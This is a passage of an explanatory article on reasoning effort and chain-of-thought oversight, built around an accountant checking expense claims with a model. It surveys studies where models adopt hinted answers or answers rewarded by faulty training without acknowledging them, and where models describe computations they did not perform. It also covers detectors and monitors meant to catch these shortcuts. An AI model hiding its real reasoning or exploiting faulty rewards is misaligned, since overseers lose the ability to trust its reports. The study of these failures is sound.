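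Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report the correlations for DeepSeek-R1 as 0.57 on average within one kind of problem and 0.97 between kinds, though the second figure compares only seven averages. They also summarise three criticisms that appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the study:

- Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and found hardly any change in accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about 2 + 2. They concluded that the length of its reasoning may be a learned habit.
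- Yueqing Hu argued that the text may help a model produce its next tokens without representing the computation behind the answer.
- Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism.

De Varda and colleagues replied that they had found a regularity in how much reasoning problems take and had not claimed a shared mechanism. They added that the length of the text can be informative even if the text isn't a faithful record. These replies are enough for the accountant, who doesn't need a model that thinks like a person. The first criticism concerns her more, because if longer reasoning doesn't improve the answers, a model that writes more on hard claims isn't using its effort well.

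Hu and Wang tested whether the match with human times depends on the effort setting. They ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the tasks, and the average correlation was almost the same at all three settings. They infer that the setting limits how much a model can write, while training determines how much it writes about each problem. The result is limited evidence for this, because the setting barely changed the number of tokens on arithmetic and so could have had little effect on the correlation there. The statistical comparison was also inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting made no difference as if it made one, below the conventional threshold of three. The ceiling account may also not apply to newer models, since Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the spatial puzzles described earlier more than doubled between its lowest and highest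 settings.

Their arithmetic results are more convincing. They compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum, such as adding two numbers or three. The models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and the larger GPT-OSS model showed the same pattern. A general habit of writing at length wouldn't produce such a specific match.

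Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, extended the comparison to problems whose difficulty isn't visible from their form. In one example, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The reader decides whether it's more likely that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. After adjusting for question length, Arthur found correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 with human response times for seven reasoning models. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, also had a correlation of 0.20, which was not statistically significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. Some of the match may therefore come from ordinary language training.

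The pattern also has exceptions. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more when squaring a number than when adding numbers and then squaring the sum. The second task includes the first, so it should be at least as hard.

### Registering difficulty and allocating effort

Suppose two clerks both take longer over complicated claims. When a claim is missing a bill, one clerk puts it aside as soon as she notices and spends the time on claims she can settle, while the other rereads it for half an hour. Their average times could be similar, and a correlation between time and difficulty wouldn't distinguish them.

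*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes registering difficulty from allocating effort. A model registers difficulty if it works longer on harder problems. Allocation is where the model puts further work once a problem has turned out to be hard.

To study allocation, Wang reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data and compared successful with failed attempts at the same problem. The main test was H-ARC, the set of 400 coloured-grid puzzles. People's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones. Among the models, the failed attempts were the longer ones. The difference between the two patterns, which statisticians call an interaction, was −0.66 in natural logarithms:

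(successful ÷ failed length for models) ÷ (successful ÷ failed time for people) = e^−0.66 ≈ 0.52

The ratio of successful to failed length was therefore only about half as large for the models as for people.

Some people seem to have given up early when they saw no way forward, while others kept trying and still failed. People made a median of 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of wrong attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed chains contained more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful chains of similar length.

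Each model answered each puzzle only once in these data. The models' pattern comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle, so it doesn't show that any one model writes more on its failed attempts than on its successful ones. Hassid and colleagues compared 20 attempts per question and did find this for several models, though on competition mathematics. The models also did poorly on the grid puzzles. QwQ-32B failed 380 of 400, which leaves few successes to compare.

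The results on two other tasks were less clear. On INTUIT, a set of short stories that require physical or social judgment, the interaction was −0.41, in the same direction as on H-ARC. On Cortes, a test of relations between things, it was −0.97, but the underlying pattern depended on the method of analysis. Successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, but the models' failed attempts were longer in a joint analysis of the 58 problems they shared. Each model had made only five to eight errors on this test, so the reversal is weak evidence.

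A long failed attempt may still be a reasonable decision, because the outcome is uncertain while the model is working. If there is no penalty for using more tokens, there is little reason to stop while some chance of success remains. Wang suggests running the same model on the same problem repeatedly with randomly assigned token limits, to measure how much continued work raises the chance of success. Persistence has a clear downside when the tokens used on one problem are no longer available for another.

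### Sharing one budget across an exam

Suppose a model has 3,000 tokens to check three claims. Checking the first takes all 3,000 and would recover $30. Checking each of the other two takes 1,500 and would recover $20. A model that works through the claims in order recovers $30, while one that skips the first recovers $40. To find the better plan, the model has to estimate what each claim is worth per token before it has used many tokens on any of them.

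In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. The model saw all the questions and their point values at once, had one token budget for the whole exam, and could work in any order. The researchers estimated how many tokens it used on each question by splitting its reasoning according to labels such as "Q7" in the text.

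The first three rows below show correlations with the number of tokens used on a question, averaged over seven models. The figures for position and difficulty are each adjusted for the other. The last row covers the five smaller models that the researchers ran themselves.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Greater difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
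| Higher point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Share of questions the model worked on | 80% | 61% | 40% |

The models mostly took the questions in the order given and put less effort into later ones, with an average correlation of −0.34 between effort and position across all exam lengths. They put more effort into harder questions, but less consistently as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to difficulty rather than a plan, because a model that had planned to put more effort into hard questions should have kept doing so under pressure.

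The share of questions the models worked on fell by half between the shortest and the longest exams. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, one of the two newest models tested, worked on about as many questions in a 20-question exam (4.7) as in a 10-question exam (4.5).

Following the printed order is reasonable if all questions carry the same points and the model can't tell which are hard, since any order is then as good as another. Ignoring the point values is harder to defend, because they were in the prompt and comparing them would have taken almost no computation. Fan and colleagues also estimated each question's points per token by having the models solve it alone with a large budget. In one version of the ten-question exams, the questions the models chose to work on matched the most valuable ones no better than chance, and the models spent 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the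 large budget.

The exams also show how a habit can look like good judgment. When the easiest questions came first and carried the most points, working in order was close to the best strategy, so from those exams alone the models might have seemed to be weighing points against effort. When the researchers put the hardest questions first, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still largely followed the printed order, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 points on average.

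When told to plan how they used the budget, the five smaller models worked on 54% of the questions in the longest exams, up from 40%, but they did not favour the more valuable questions. In exams with 20 questions, every model scored lower than when it answered each question separately with one twentieth of the budget. The average gap was five points. With five questions, sharing the budget gave slightly better results than answering separately. Poor allocation may not explain the whole five-point gap, because separate prompts also prevent the questions from interfering with one another.

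Models can shorten their reasoning when several questions share a prompt. *DRQA* (2025) gives an example in which a model used 648 tokens to answer three questions together and 1,205 to answer them separately. This alone doesn't show that the model cut the least useful parts of its reasoning.

### Newer models, with and without tools

The studies of human response times used models from 2025 or earlier, and the most recent model tested on the exams was DeepSeek-V4. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order, with one budget for all six. The subjects were mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used on such contests without a limit.

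To separate poor allocation from lack of ability, the researchers first ran each problem alone at several budgets, five times at each. From the success rates they calculated the best way to divide the contest budget among the six problems, and compared the resulting score with the model's actual one:

gap ratio = (best-allocation score − actual score) ÷ best-allocation score

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 0.60 programming problems per contest without tools and with the tight budget. With the best allocation, it would have solved 1.88, so the gap ratio was 68%.

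The best allocation scored higher in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting. That count is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation used success rates that the model could not know. It also picked the best of many noisy estimates, which makes the result too high for the same reason that figures for perfect stopping are too high. The size of the gap is more informative. These are averages over the three subjects at the looser budget:

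| Model | Gap without tools | Gap with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26% | 6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 23% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 21% |
| Hy-3 | 23% | 68% |

When the models had tools that let them run code and see how many actions they had left, all but one came closer to the best allocation. Claude Opus 4.8 also had almost no gap on mathematics and abstract puzzles with the tight budget, though its gap on programming was 37%. Because the calculation is so generous, a gap of a few per cent may not reflect any loss from the model's own choices.

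Some of the largest gaps have little to do with planning. GPT-5.5's gap was 82% on abstract puzzles without tools and with the tight budget. But that budget was only about 36 tokens for six puzzles, so the model could do little more than write down its answers.

Wang and colleagues also compared the contests with an equal split of the budget. At the looser budget without tools, the equal split did better for three of the six models according to their summary, and for four according to their detailed results. This comparison is biased against the models' own choices because it counted a problem as solved if any recorded attempt had succeeded within a sixth of the budget. A model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

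Position mattered here too, as every model without tools was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. The study also examined problems that a model using tools had missed but the best allocation would have solved. With the tight budget, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 most often missed these problems because they had used up the budget on others. With the looser budget, GPT-5.5 most often stopped after making partial progress, on problems it had solved when given them alone, with few enough tokens to fit the budget. An overseer who looked only for wasted tokens would miss cases like these, where the model stops too early.

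When the researchers made three of the models look at every problem before returning to any, all three solved more programming problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 2.60 to 4.10. But the results on mathematics and abstract puzzles were mixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that running a program gives clear evidence of whether more work will help, while a quick look at a mathematics problem often doesn't.

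### Why both findings can be true

A model's reasoning can get longer as problems get harder without the model deciding how much effort to use. If it writes one line for each item on a claim, a claim with 15 items produces a longer chain of reasoning than a claim with three. That could explain why the length of reasoning follows even small differences between sums. To allocate effort, the model also has to compare problems and give up on some of them. If developers reward a model for solving one problem at a time, it gets little practice at this, although they can also train models to budget their effort.

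The contests with tools suggest that the best models of mid-2026 allocate effort much better than the exam results imply, at least when they can see how much of the budget remains. The contests don't show whether these models respond to stakes, because every problem was worth one point. None of these studies tested the models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

The accountant can test her model with 20 past claims whose errors she knows. She puts them all in one prompt, then submits them again in reverse order. If the model misses errors mainly in the second half of the list both times, its skimming depends on position rather than on which claims are simple. She can then repeat the test after changing the currencies on some of the claims so that the same figures represent much more money. If the model checks those claims no more carefully than before, she shouldn't rely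 on it to decide which claims deserve attention, and would do better to submit claims one at a time.

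## Judging a shortcut from the written reasoning

The accountant can now look more closely at the chains of thought that first made her suspicious. Even an error-free chain of thought can have little to do with the verdict, and the verdict can be right despite a blunder in the reasoning.

It helps to ask three separate questions about a chain of thought:

- Is it sound? Each step should follow from the claim and the steps before it.
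- Is it faithful? Faithfulness is the degree to which the text reflects what produced the answer.
- Is it monitorable? Monitorability is the degree to which a given overseer can detect what she is looking for from the text.

The accountant can check soundness with a calculator. Faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model, which she can't see. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text, since an experienced auditor may notice things the accountant would miss.

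### Four ways to approve one claim

Suppose an employee claims $328.10 for a taxi ($31.50), a dinner ($84.20) and a hotel night ($212.40). The total is correct, so the model should approve it. These four invented chains of thought all end in approval:

| | Written reasoning | What produced the approval |
|---|---|---|
| A valid step left out | 31.50 + 84.20 + 212.40 = 328.10, which matches. | The model added the three amounts |
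| A stated approximation | Roughly 30 + 85 + 210 = 325, close enough to 328.10. | The rough sum |
| An unstated guess | I added the items and they match the total. | The total was not a round number |
| A false step | 31.50 + 84.20 = 113.70, and 113.70 + 212.40 = 328.10. | The model copied the claimed total |

The chain that skips a step leaves out the subtotal, $115.70, which any reader can fill in. The approximation is also faithful, and because it shows the method, the accountant can work out which errors it would miss. It would probably miss a total that was a few dollars too high.

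The false step is easy to catch. The taxi and the dinner come to $115.70, and adding the hotel to the wrong subtotal would give $326.10. The two errors cancel out, so someone who checked only the verdict would miss both.

The unstated guess should worry her most, because all its figures are right and its only false statement is that an addition took place. She can't be sure even about the chain that leaves out a step, because the text could have been the same if the model had copied $328.10 from the claim instead of adding.

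### Unsound leaps that end in right answers

Real models also make false steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with correct answers. A language model searched each solution for plainly invalid, unacknowledged deductions that made the answer easier to reach, and the researchers reviewed every solution it flagged.

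| Model | Correct solutions | Share with an unsound leap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode off | 69 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode on | 114 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 81 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) | 172 | 1.2% |

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. The only answer is *n* = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The response contains no such examination, and one failed example can't rule out infinitely many cases.

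The exact rates are uncertain. The two DeepSeek percentages represent only three and two solutions, respectively. When a newer model did the flagging, the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose to 34.8% with reasoning mode off and 22.8% with it on. The rate was still lower with reasoning mode on, but the number of leaps flagged depends partly on which model does the flagging.

These rates cover only solutions with the right answer, so they don't measure how often leaps accompany wrong ones. In a follow-up test, Arcuschin and colleagues took the 13 problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had leapt and had it solve each one twice more, again with its reasoning mode off. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a leap, and only 5 of those were right. Of the 9 without a leap, 8 were right. The numbers are small, but on these problems a leap was a good reason to distrust the answer.

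The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise their own illogical leaps. In a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its flawed solutions, which the researchers take as a sign that it was aware of the errors. However, it also flagged a step in 40 of its other 56 solutions, where the researchers had confirmed none. A model that objects to most solutions will catch the flawed ones too, so this is weak evidence of awareness. The result is also a reason for caution about having a model review its own work.

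### When the text misdescribes the computation

A different kind of mistake occurs when the written reasoning is sound but isn't what the model did. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, although it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with the last digit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing sums "in its head".

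The model described a correct way to add, but not the method it had used. The description also came after the answer, like the explanation of the sugar cube. Similarly, if the accountant asked the model how it had checked a claim, it would probably describe what a careful clerk does, whatever it had done itself.

Chains of thought written before the answer can also be misleading. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found that it internally represented the step it had written down, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. This doesn't prove there was no calculation, because their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model.

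An overseer who can't inspect a model's internals can check its written reasoning by also asking the question in reverse. Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer must be yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to answer no to both questions about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked the reverse, it answered no on the grounds that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might look acceptable alone, but the model could not have reached both by applying one rule consistently.

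The share of pairs with a strong inconsistency of this kind ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget to about 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Changing the order of the names may have led some models to recall different facts. But in a typical model, about 18% of the inconsistent pairs used the same facts with different arguments, which faulty recall can't explain. Response length was almost unrelated to whether a pair was inconsistent.

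The accountant can do something similar by asking in separate prompts whether a claimed total is correct and whether it is wrong. If the model answers yes to both, at least one of its explanations can't be trusted, however well it reads.

### Why a chain of thought is not an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, make the general case against relying on written reasoning. In the version from November 2026, they set four conditions for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation:

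- Each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the result.
- The conclusion depends on the written reasoning.
- The text mentions every factor that was critical to the answer.
- The reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic.

The last condition, soundness, doesn't fit well with the others. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason badly, in which case an accurate record of its reasoning would be unsound. An overseer should therefore judge soundness separately from accuracy. If the model wrote "the total isn't round, so I approve it", and that was its real reason, the accountant would have an excellent explanation of the decision even though the argument is poor.

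Their evidence that models fail the other conditions includes experiments in which researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. Models often adopted the suggestion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note the objection that such tests can overstate how unfaithful models are.

They give two reasons why a model's written reasoning is likely to differ from its actual calculations. A language model does many calculations in parallel, but text can only describe them one after another, so it leaves some out. A model may also have several ways to reach the same answer. In one of their examples, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the true step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning, so the answer didn't depend on that step.

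The paper also warns that researchers trust chains of thought too much. Of 1,000 recent papers on them, 21.7% based a method or safety argument on the assumption that they are faithful. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the percentage is an estimate.

Barez and colleagues describe a text that leaves out a hidden shortcut as "lossy, not false", and useful once other tests have confirmed it. That is too generous to the addition example, where the model described a procedure it hadn't used. But they also discuss the view that models need the text on hard tasks, where they can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. If the accountant's model finds errors in 30-item claims only when it writes out the running total, it is probably using that total, though on a three-item claim it might write the total without using it.

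### Detecting an answer chosen too early

If the text can't reveal a hidden shortcut, the model's probabilities might. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, look for the moment at which a model commits itself to an answer. They cut the chain of thought after each step, as in the studies of overthinking, but read the probabilities of the answer's first token instead of recording a full answer. They measure how spread out these probabilities are by their entropy:

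entropy = − the sum, over all possible next tokens, of (probability × logarithm of the probability)

If four tokens have a probability of 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Entropy that falls gradually suggests that the model settled on its answer as it worked, while entropy close to zero from the first step suggests that it had already chosen. The detector combines the entropy values from all the steps into one score, which is higher the earlier the model commits.

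Zhang and colleagues tested this in three situations. In the first, the prompt attributed the correct answer to a Stanford professor. In the second, the model had been trained on questions that hid the answer, for example as the question's number. In the third, training had rewarded certain wrong answers as well as right ones. They counted a response as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the faulty reward. They compared their detector with GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and looked for signs of a shortcut.

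| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Early commitment: chance of ranking a shortcut above a faithful response | 78–95% | 64–77% |
| Early commitment: F1 score | 0.73–0.95 | 0.63–0.80 |
| GPT-4o reading the text: F1 score | 0.59–0.66 | 0.22–0.63 |

A detector that guessed would score 50% in the top row. The F1 score combines the share of shortcuts a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover three models and all three situations. Early commitment was the better signal throughout, though only slightly in some of the code tests. The models' own confidence ratings were a poor signal, and were often lower when the models had taken a shortcut.

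The three models had only three to four billion parameters. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one might read the text better. The method also requires access to token probabilities and the ability to interrupt the reasoning, which rules out many commercial models.

A more basic difficulty is that a model can be confident early because it already knows the answer, as it might with 2 + 2. Models also answered many of Guan and colleagues' questions correctly without any reasoning. An older paper, *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning*, found that models' reasoning was less faithful on easier addition tasks, as we would expect if they didn't need the text.

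Zhang and colleagues count a response as faithful if the model gets the answer right without the hint, even if the model simply knows the answer. But their mathematics test contains only difficult questions, and few models of this size would know the answers immediately. The results therefore don't show how often the detector would wrongly flag responses to easy questions.

Such alarms could far outnumber the useful ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims involve a harmful shortcut and the detector catches 45 of them. If the model can reach the right verdict immediately on 300 of the other claims, and the detector flags all 300, only 45 of its 345 alarms, or 13%, are correct.

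To test whether the signal separates the two cases, researchers could first ask each question without a hint or reasoning, to identify those the model already answers correctly. They could then add a misleading hint to some of the questions it answered correctly and some it didn't, and report the false alarms for each group. A detector of harmful shortcuts should not flag a response when the model could already answer correctly and ignores the hint.

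The accountant can go back to her invented claims to find out what the model's choice depended on, because its confidence shows only the point at which it chose. A model that works out the right verdict at once and a model that relies on round totals could be equally confident from the start, but only the first would send back a claim whose total is wrong but not round.

### What training for brevity does to the text

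Developers increasingly train models to write less, and a common worry is that this removes the parts of the text an overseer needs. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three open reasoning models with four to eight billion parameters. They trained the models with a hard limit on length, a target length given in the prompt, or a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. They tried three target lengths, which made five settings per model and 15 combinations in total.

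To measure faithfulness, they checked whether the text helps someone predict what the model will do on a similar case. Other language models saw its answer about one patient, for example, and predicted its answer about another, with and without reading the reasoning:

gain from the reasoning = (accuracy with it − accuracy without it) ÷ (100% − accuracy without it)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. This gain was significantly lower after training in 11 of the 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B, training with a target length shortened the reasoning by about 70% and lowered the gain from 38.4% to about 21%. But for Qwen3-8B, the reward for relative brevity shortened the reasoning by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%.

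The trained models had become less consistent, which accounted for more of the losses than missing explanations did. Their answers to the same question varied more from one attempt to the next. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After one version of the training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the range just below it, and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its text still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Across the 15 settings, the change in the gain had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length.

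A low score on this measure doesn't prove that the text misdescribes the model, because even an accurate account of an erratic decision won't help anyone predict the next one. The distinction may hardly matter to the accountant, because she reads the reasoning to learn how the model will treat other claims.

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave another model only the chain of thought and asked whether a cue had influenced the answer. In one set of tests, the cue was information about the user's opinions, such as old messages that revealed their politics. The monitor's score, where 1 is perfect, never fell by more than 0.08, even when the chain of thought was up to 70% shorter. In the other set, the cue was a sentence in a medical question that suggested a wrong diagnosis, for instance by saying that most colleagues favoured it. For most of the trained models, the score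 fell by 0.1 or less, but it fell by more than 0.2 for all three models trained with the smallest target, 512 tokens. On Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The loss depended on how far training had shortened the text from its original length. At the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B still wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after training with the hard limit, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. So no fixed number of tokens separates readable reasoning from unreadable reasoning. If the accountant's provider updates the model and its chains of thought shrink by two thirds, she should test again whether she can spot a bad approval by reading them, even if they look long enough.

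She also can't rely on searching the text for the suspicious cue. With the smallest target, the suggested diagnosis no longer appeared in some chains. In others it appeared only as agreeing with a medical argument, so a reader had no reason to think it had determined the answer.

### Why each claim needs its own evidence

If faithfulness can fall while monitorability holds, a test of one can't replace a test of the other. Li, Ma and colleagues argue this in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026) and support it with two cases.

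In one study, DeepSeek-14B analysed computer code for security flaws. Switching off an internal signal linked to identifying a flaw changed 15 of its 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 when the researchers switched off random signals. This suggests that the written step of identifying a flaw had some counterpart inside the model, although the difference was only borderline statistically significant. A jury of three language models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but agreed with human graders only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched the human graders 53% of the time. Two human experts with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so much of the disagreement came from the jury's errors.

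In the other case, the same model answered factual questions while the prompt attributed a wrong answer to an expert. In all 22 cases, a monitor correctly identified whether this had swayed the model. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the perfect score is no evidence that the reasoning was faithful or even useful. Seven attempts to find a specific part of the model that carried the influence failed.

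The cases are small, and a stronger jury might have done better on the first. They still show that an overseer could mistakenly blame the model's written reasoning when their own checker is too weak, or credit the reasoning when the answer alone was enough to reveal the shortcut.

Li, Ma and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about written reasoning to state which property it concerns, what text the evidence comes from, and which links in the argument they have tested and which they have assumed. The kind of text matters because some providers release only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out doubts and abandoned attempts. Before saying that reading the chains of thought helps her catch bad approvals, the accountant should grade one set of past claims with the text and a comparable set without it, and compare the results.

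### How to read short and long chains

The evidence suggests that everyday readers can't tell whether reasoning is sound from its length alone. A one-line sum may be complete, and two pages of reasoning may contain an unsupported leap or describe a check the model never made. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using the written reasoning more to discount unreliable answers than to certify good ones.

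The accountant can apply this by choosing claims to recheck at random from both the short and the long chains. If she finds a false step, she rechecks that claim even when the verdict looks right. If she finds none, the claim stays in the pool for her other tests, such as changing a total to see whether the verdict changes accordingly.

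## Deciding whether to accept, limit or correct a shortcut

The accountant now knows which rule the model follows, where it fails and what longer reasoning would change. To act on this, she has to express the results in money. The model should reason for longer when

gain in accuracy × cost of an error > cost of the extra reasoning

She has to measure the gain on claims whose answers she knows, because it can turn out to be zero or negative.

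The round-figure rule is an easy case. On last year's 10,000 claims, it would have produced 550 wrong verdicts at a cost of $3,900, or about $7.09 each. Suppose the model instead adds up the items, using 4,800 more tokens per claim, and is right 99% of the time. Accuracy rises by 4.5 percentage points, which saves about 32 cents a claim if the remaining errors cost as much on average. At $10 per million tokens, the extra reasoning costs 4.8 cents a claim. She should correct the rule, and this would be true even if an error cost only a sixth as much.

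### A closer decision

Suppose the model then switches to a rough sum, rounding each amount before adding. This is right on 97% of ordinary claims, 2 points below the 99% for full reasoning. The extra $0.048 for full reasoning is therefore worth spending only if an error costs more than $0.048 ÷ 0.02, or $2.40.

Now suppose that 5% of claims are very long. Rounding errors add up on these, and the rough sum is right only 60% of the time, while full reasoning is still right 99% of the time:

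- Accuracy of the rough sum: 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% = 95.15%
- Gain from full reasoning: 99% − 95.15% = 3.85 points
- Break-even cost of an error: $0.048 ÷ 0.0385 ≈ $1.25

A test set without long claims would have put the break-even point almost twice as high. But the accountant doesn't have to treat all claims alike. On the long ones alone, the gain is 39 points, and full reasoning pays once an error costs more than about 12 cents. She can limit the shortcut to ordinary claims and have the model reason fully about the rest. These are the total costs for 10,000 claims, counting errors and extra tokens:

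| Cost of an error | Rough sum on all claims | Rough sum on ordinary claims only | Full reasoning on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $485 | $314 | $580 |
| $2 | $970 | $604 | $680 |
| $5 | $2,425 | $1,474 | $980 |

Limiting the shortcut is cheapest when an error costs between 12 cents and $2.40, but it depends on recognising the unusual claims. Long claims are easy to spot by counting items, but if she caught only 80% of them, the cost of limiting the shortcut with $2 errors would rise from $604 to $677, barely less than using full reasoning on every claim.

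The calculation also distinguishes approximations from harmful fallacies. An approximation is a shortcut whose errors cost less than preventing them would, in the cases where the model uses it. A harmful fallacy is an unsound step or rule whose errors cost more than the reasoning or checking that would prevent them. On ordinary claims, treating the rough sum as exact is an approximation if each error costs $2 and a harmful fallacy if each error costs $5.

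The user's waiting time may cost more than the tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* also includes that time in the cost, at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. If the accountant's model writes 100 tokens a second and she waits for each answer, 4,800 tokens take 48 seconds and cost about 45 cents of her time. The break-even point for ordinary claims then rises from $2.40 to nearly $25. If the model processes the claims overnight, nobody waits and the break-even point stays at $2.40.

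### When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

If more reasoning makes a model less accurate, higher stakes only strengthen the case against it. *SLMJury* (2026) reports such a case among small models that judge whether somebody else's solution is correct. On GSM-Plus, a set of mathematical word problems, Qwen2.5-3B judged 96.01% of solutions correctly when limited to a ten-token verdict, but only 85.50% when allowed up to 8,192 tokens. When it reasoned at length, the model tended to follow the solution and accept its plausible steps, even when the final answer was wrong.

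If a wrong verdict costs $1,000, those 10.51 lost points cost about $105 per solution. High stakes still justify checking the answer, but in another way. The accountant's model could make the same mistake if employees attach their own calculations, so she could hide these from it or have a program do the addition. She can apply the decision rule to a human check too. If a clerk costs $3 per claim and raises accuracy from 96% to 99.5%, the check saves money once an error costs more than about $86.

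This result comes from one very small model on one kind of task. In the same study, a slightly larger model, Qwen3-4B, gained 23.12 points from longer reasoning on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

### Errors that recur

The decision rule uses average accuracy, which doesn't show whether errors are scattered or repeated. Suppose two models each get 3% of claims wrong. The first makes unrelated errors, so if it checks every claim three times and takes the majority verdict, its error rate falls to about 0.26%. The second always misreads one hotel chain's bills, so it makes the same error all three times and its error rate stays at 3%.

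The total cost of a repeated error can also exceed the cost of one error multiplied by the number of times it occurs, so the accountant should estimate the cost of the whole pattern. An employee who stays at that hotel chain every week may lose money every week, and a tax mistake that seems trivial on one claim can lead to an audit after a thousand. If many companies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, while each sees only that its results are good on average.

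She can find such patterns by running each test claim several times and calculating accuracy separately for each kind of claim. One run per claim is not enough to tell whether an error recurs or happened by chance. Zhou and colleagues could trace most losses to a few problems because they repeated their continuations.

One advantage of a recurring error is that a single repair can remove it everywhere. A line of code that sends that hotel chain's bills to a clerk would be enough.

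### Effort settings

The simplest remedy for a shortcut is to raise the model's effort setting. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels for its newest models. Most of these models default to "high", but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to "medium". Google Cloud's *Thinking* lists three levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the middle one is the default.

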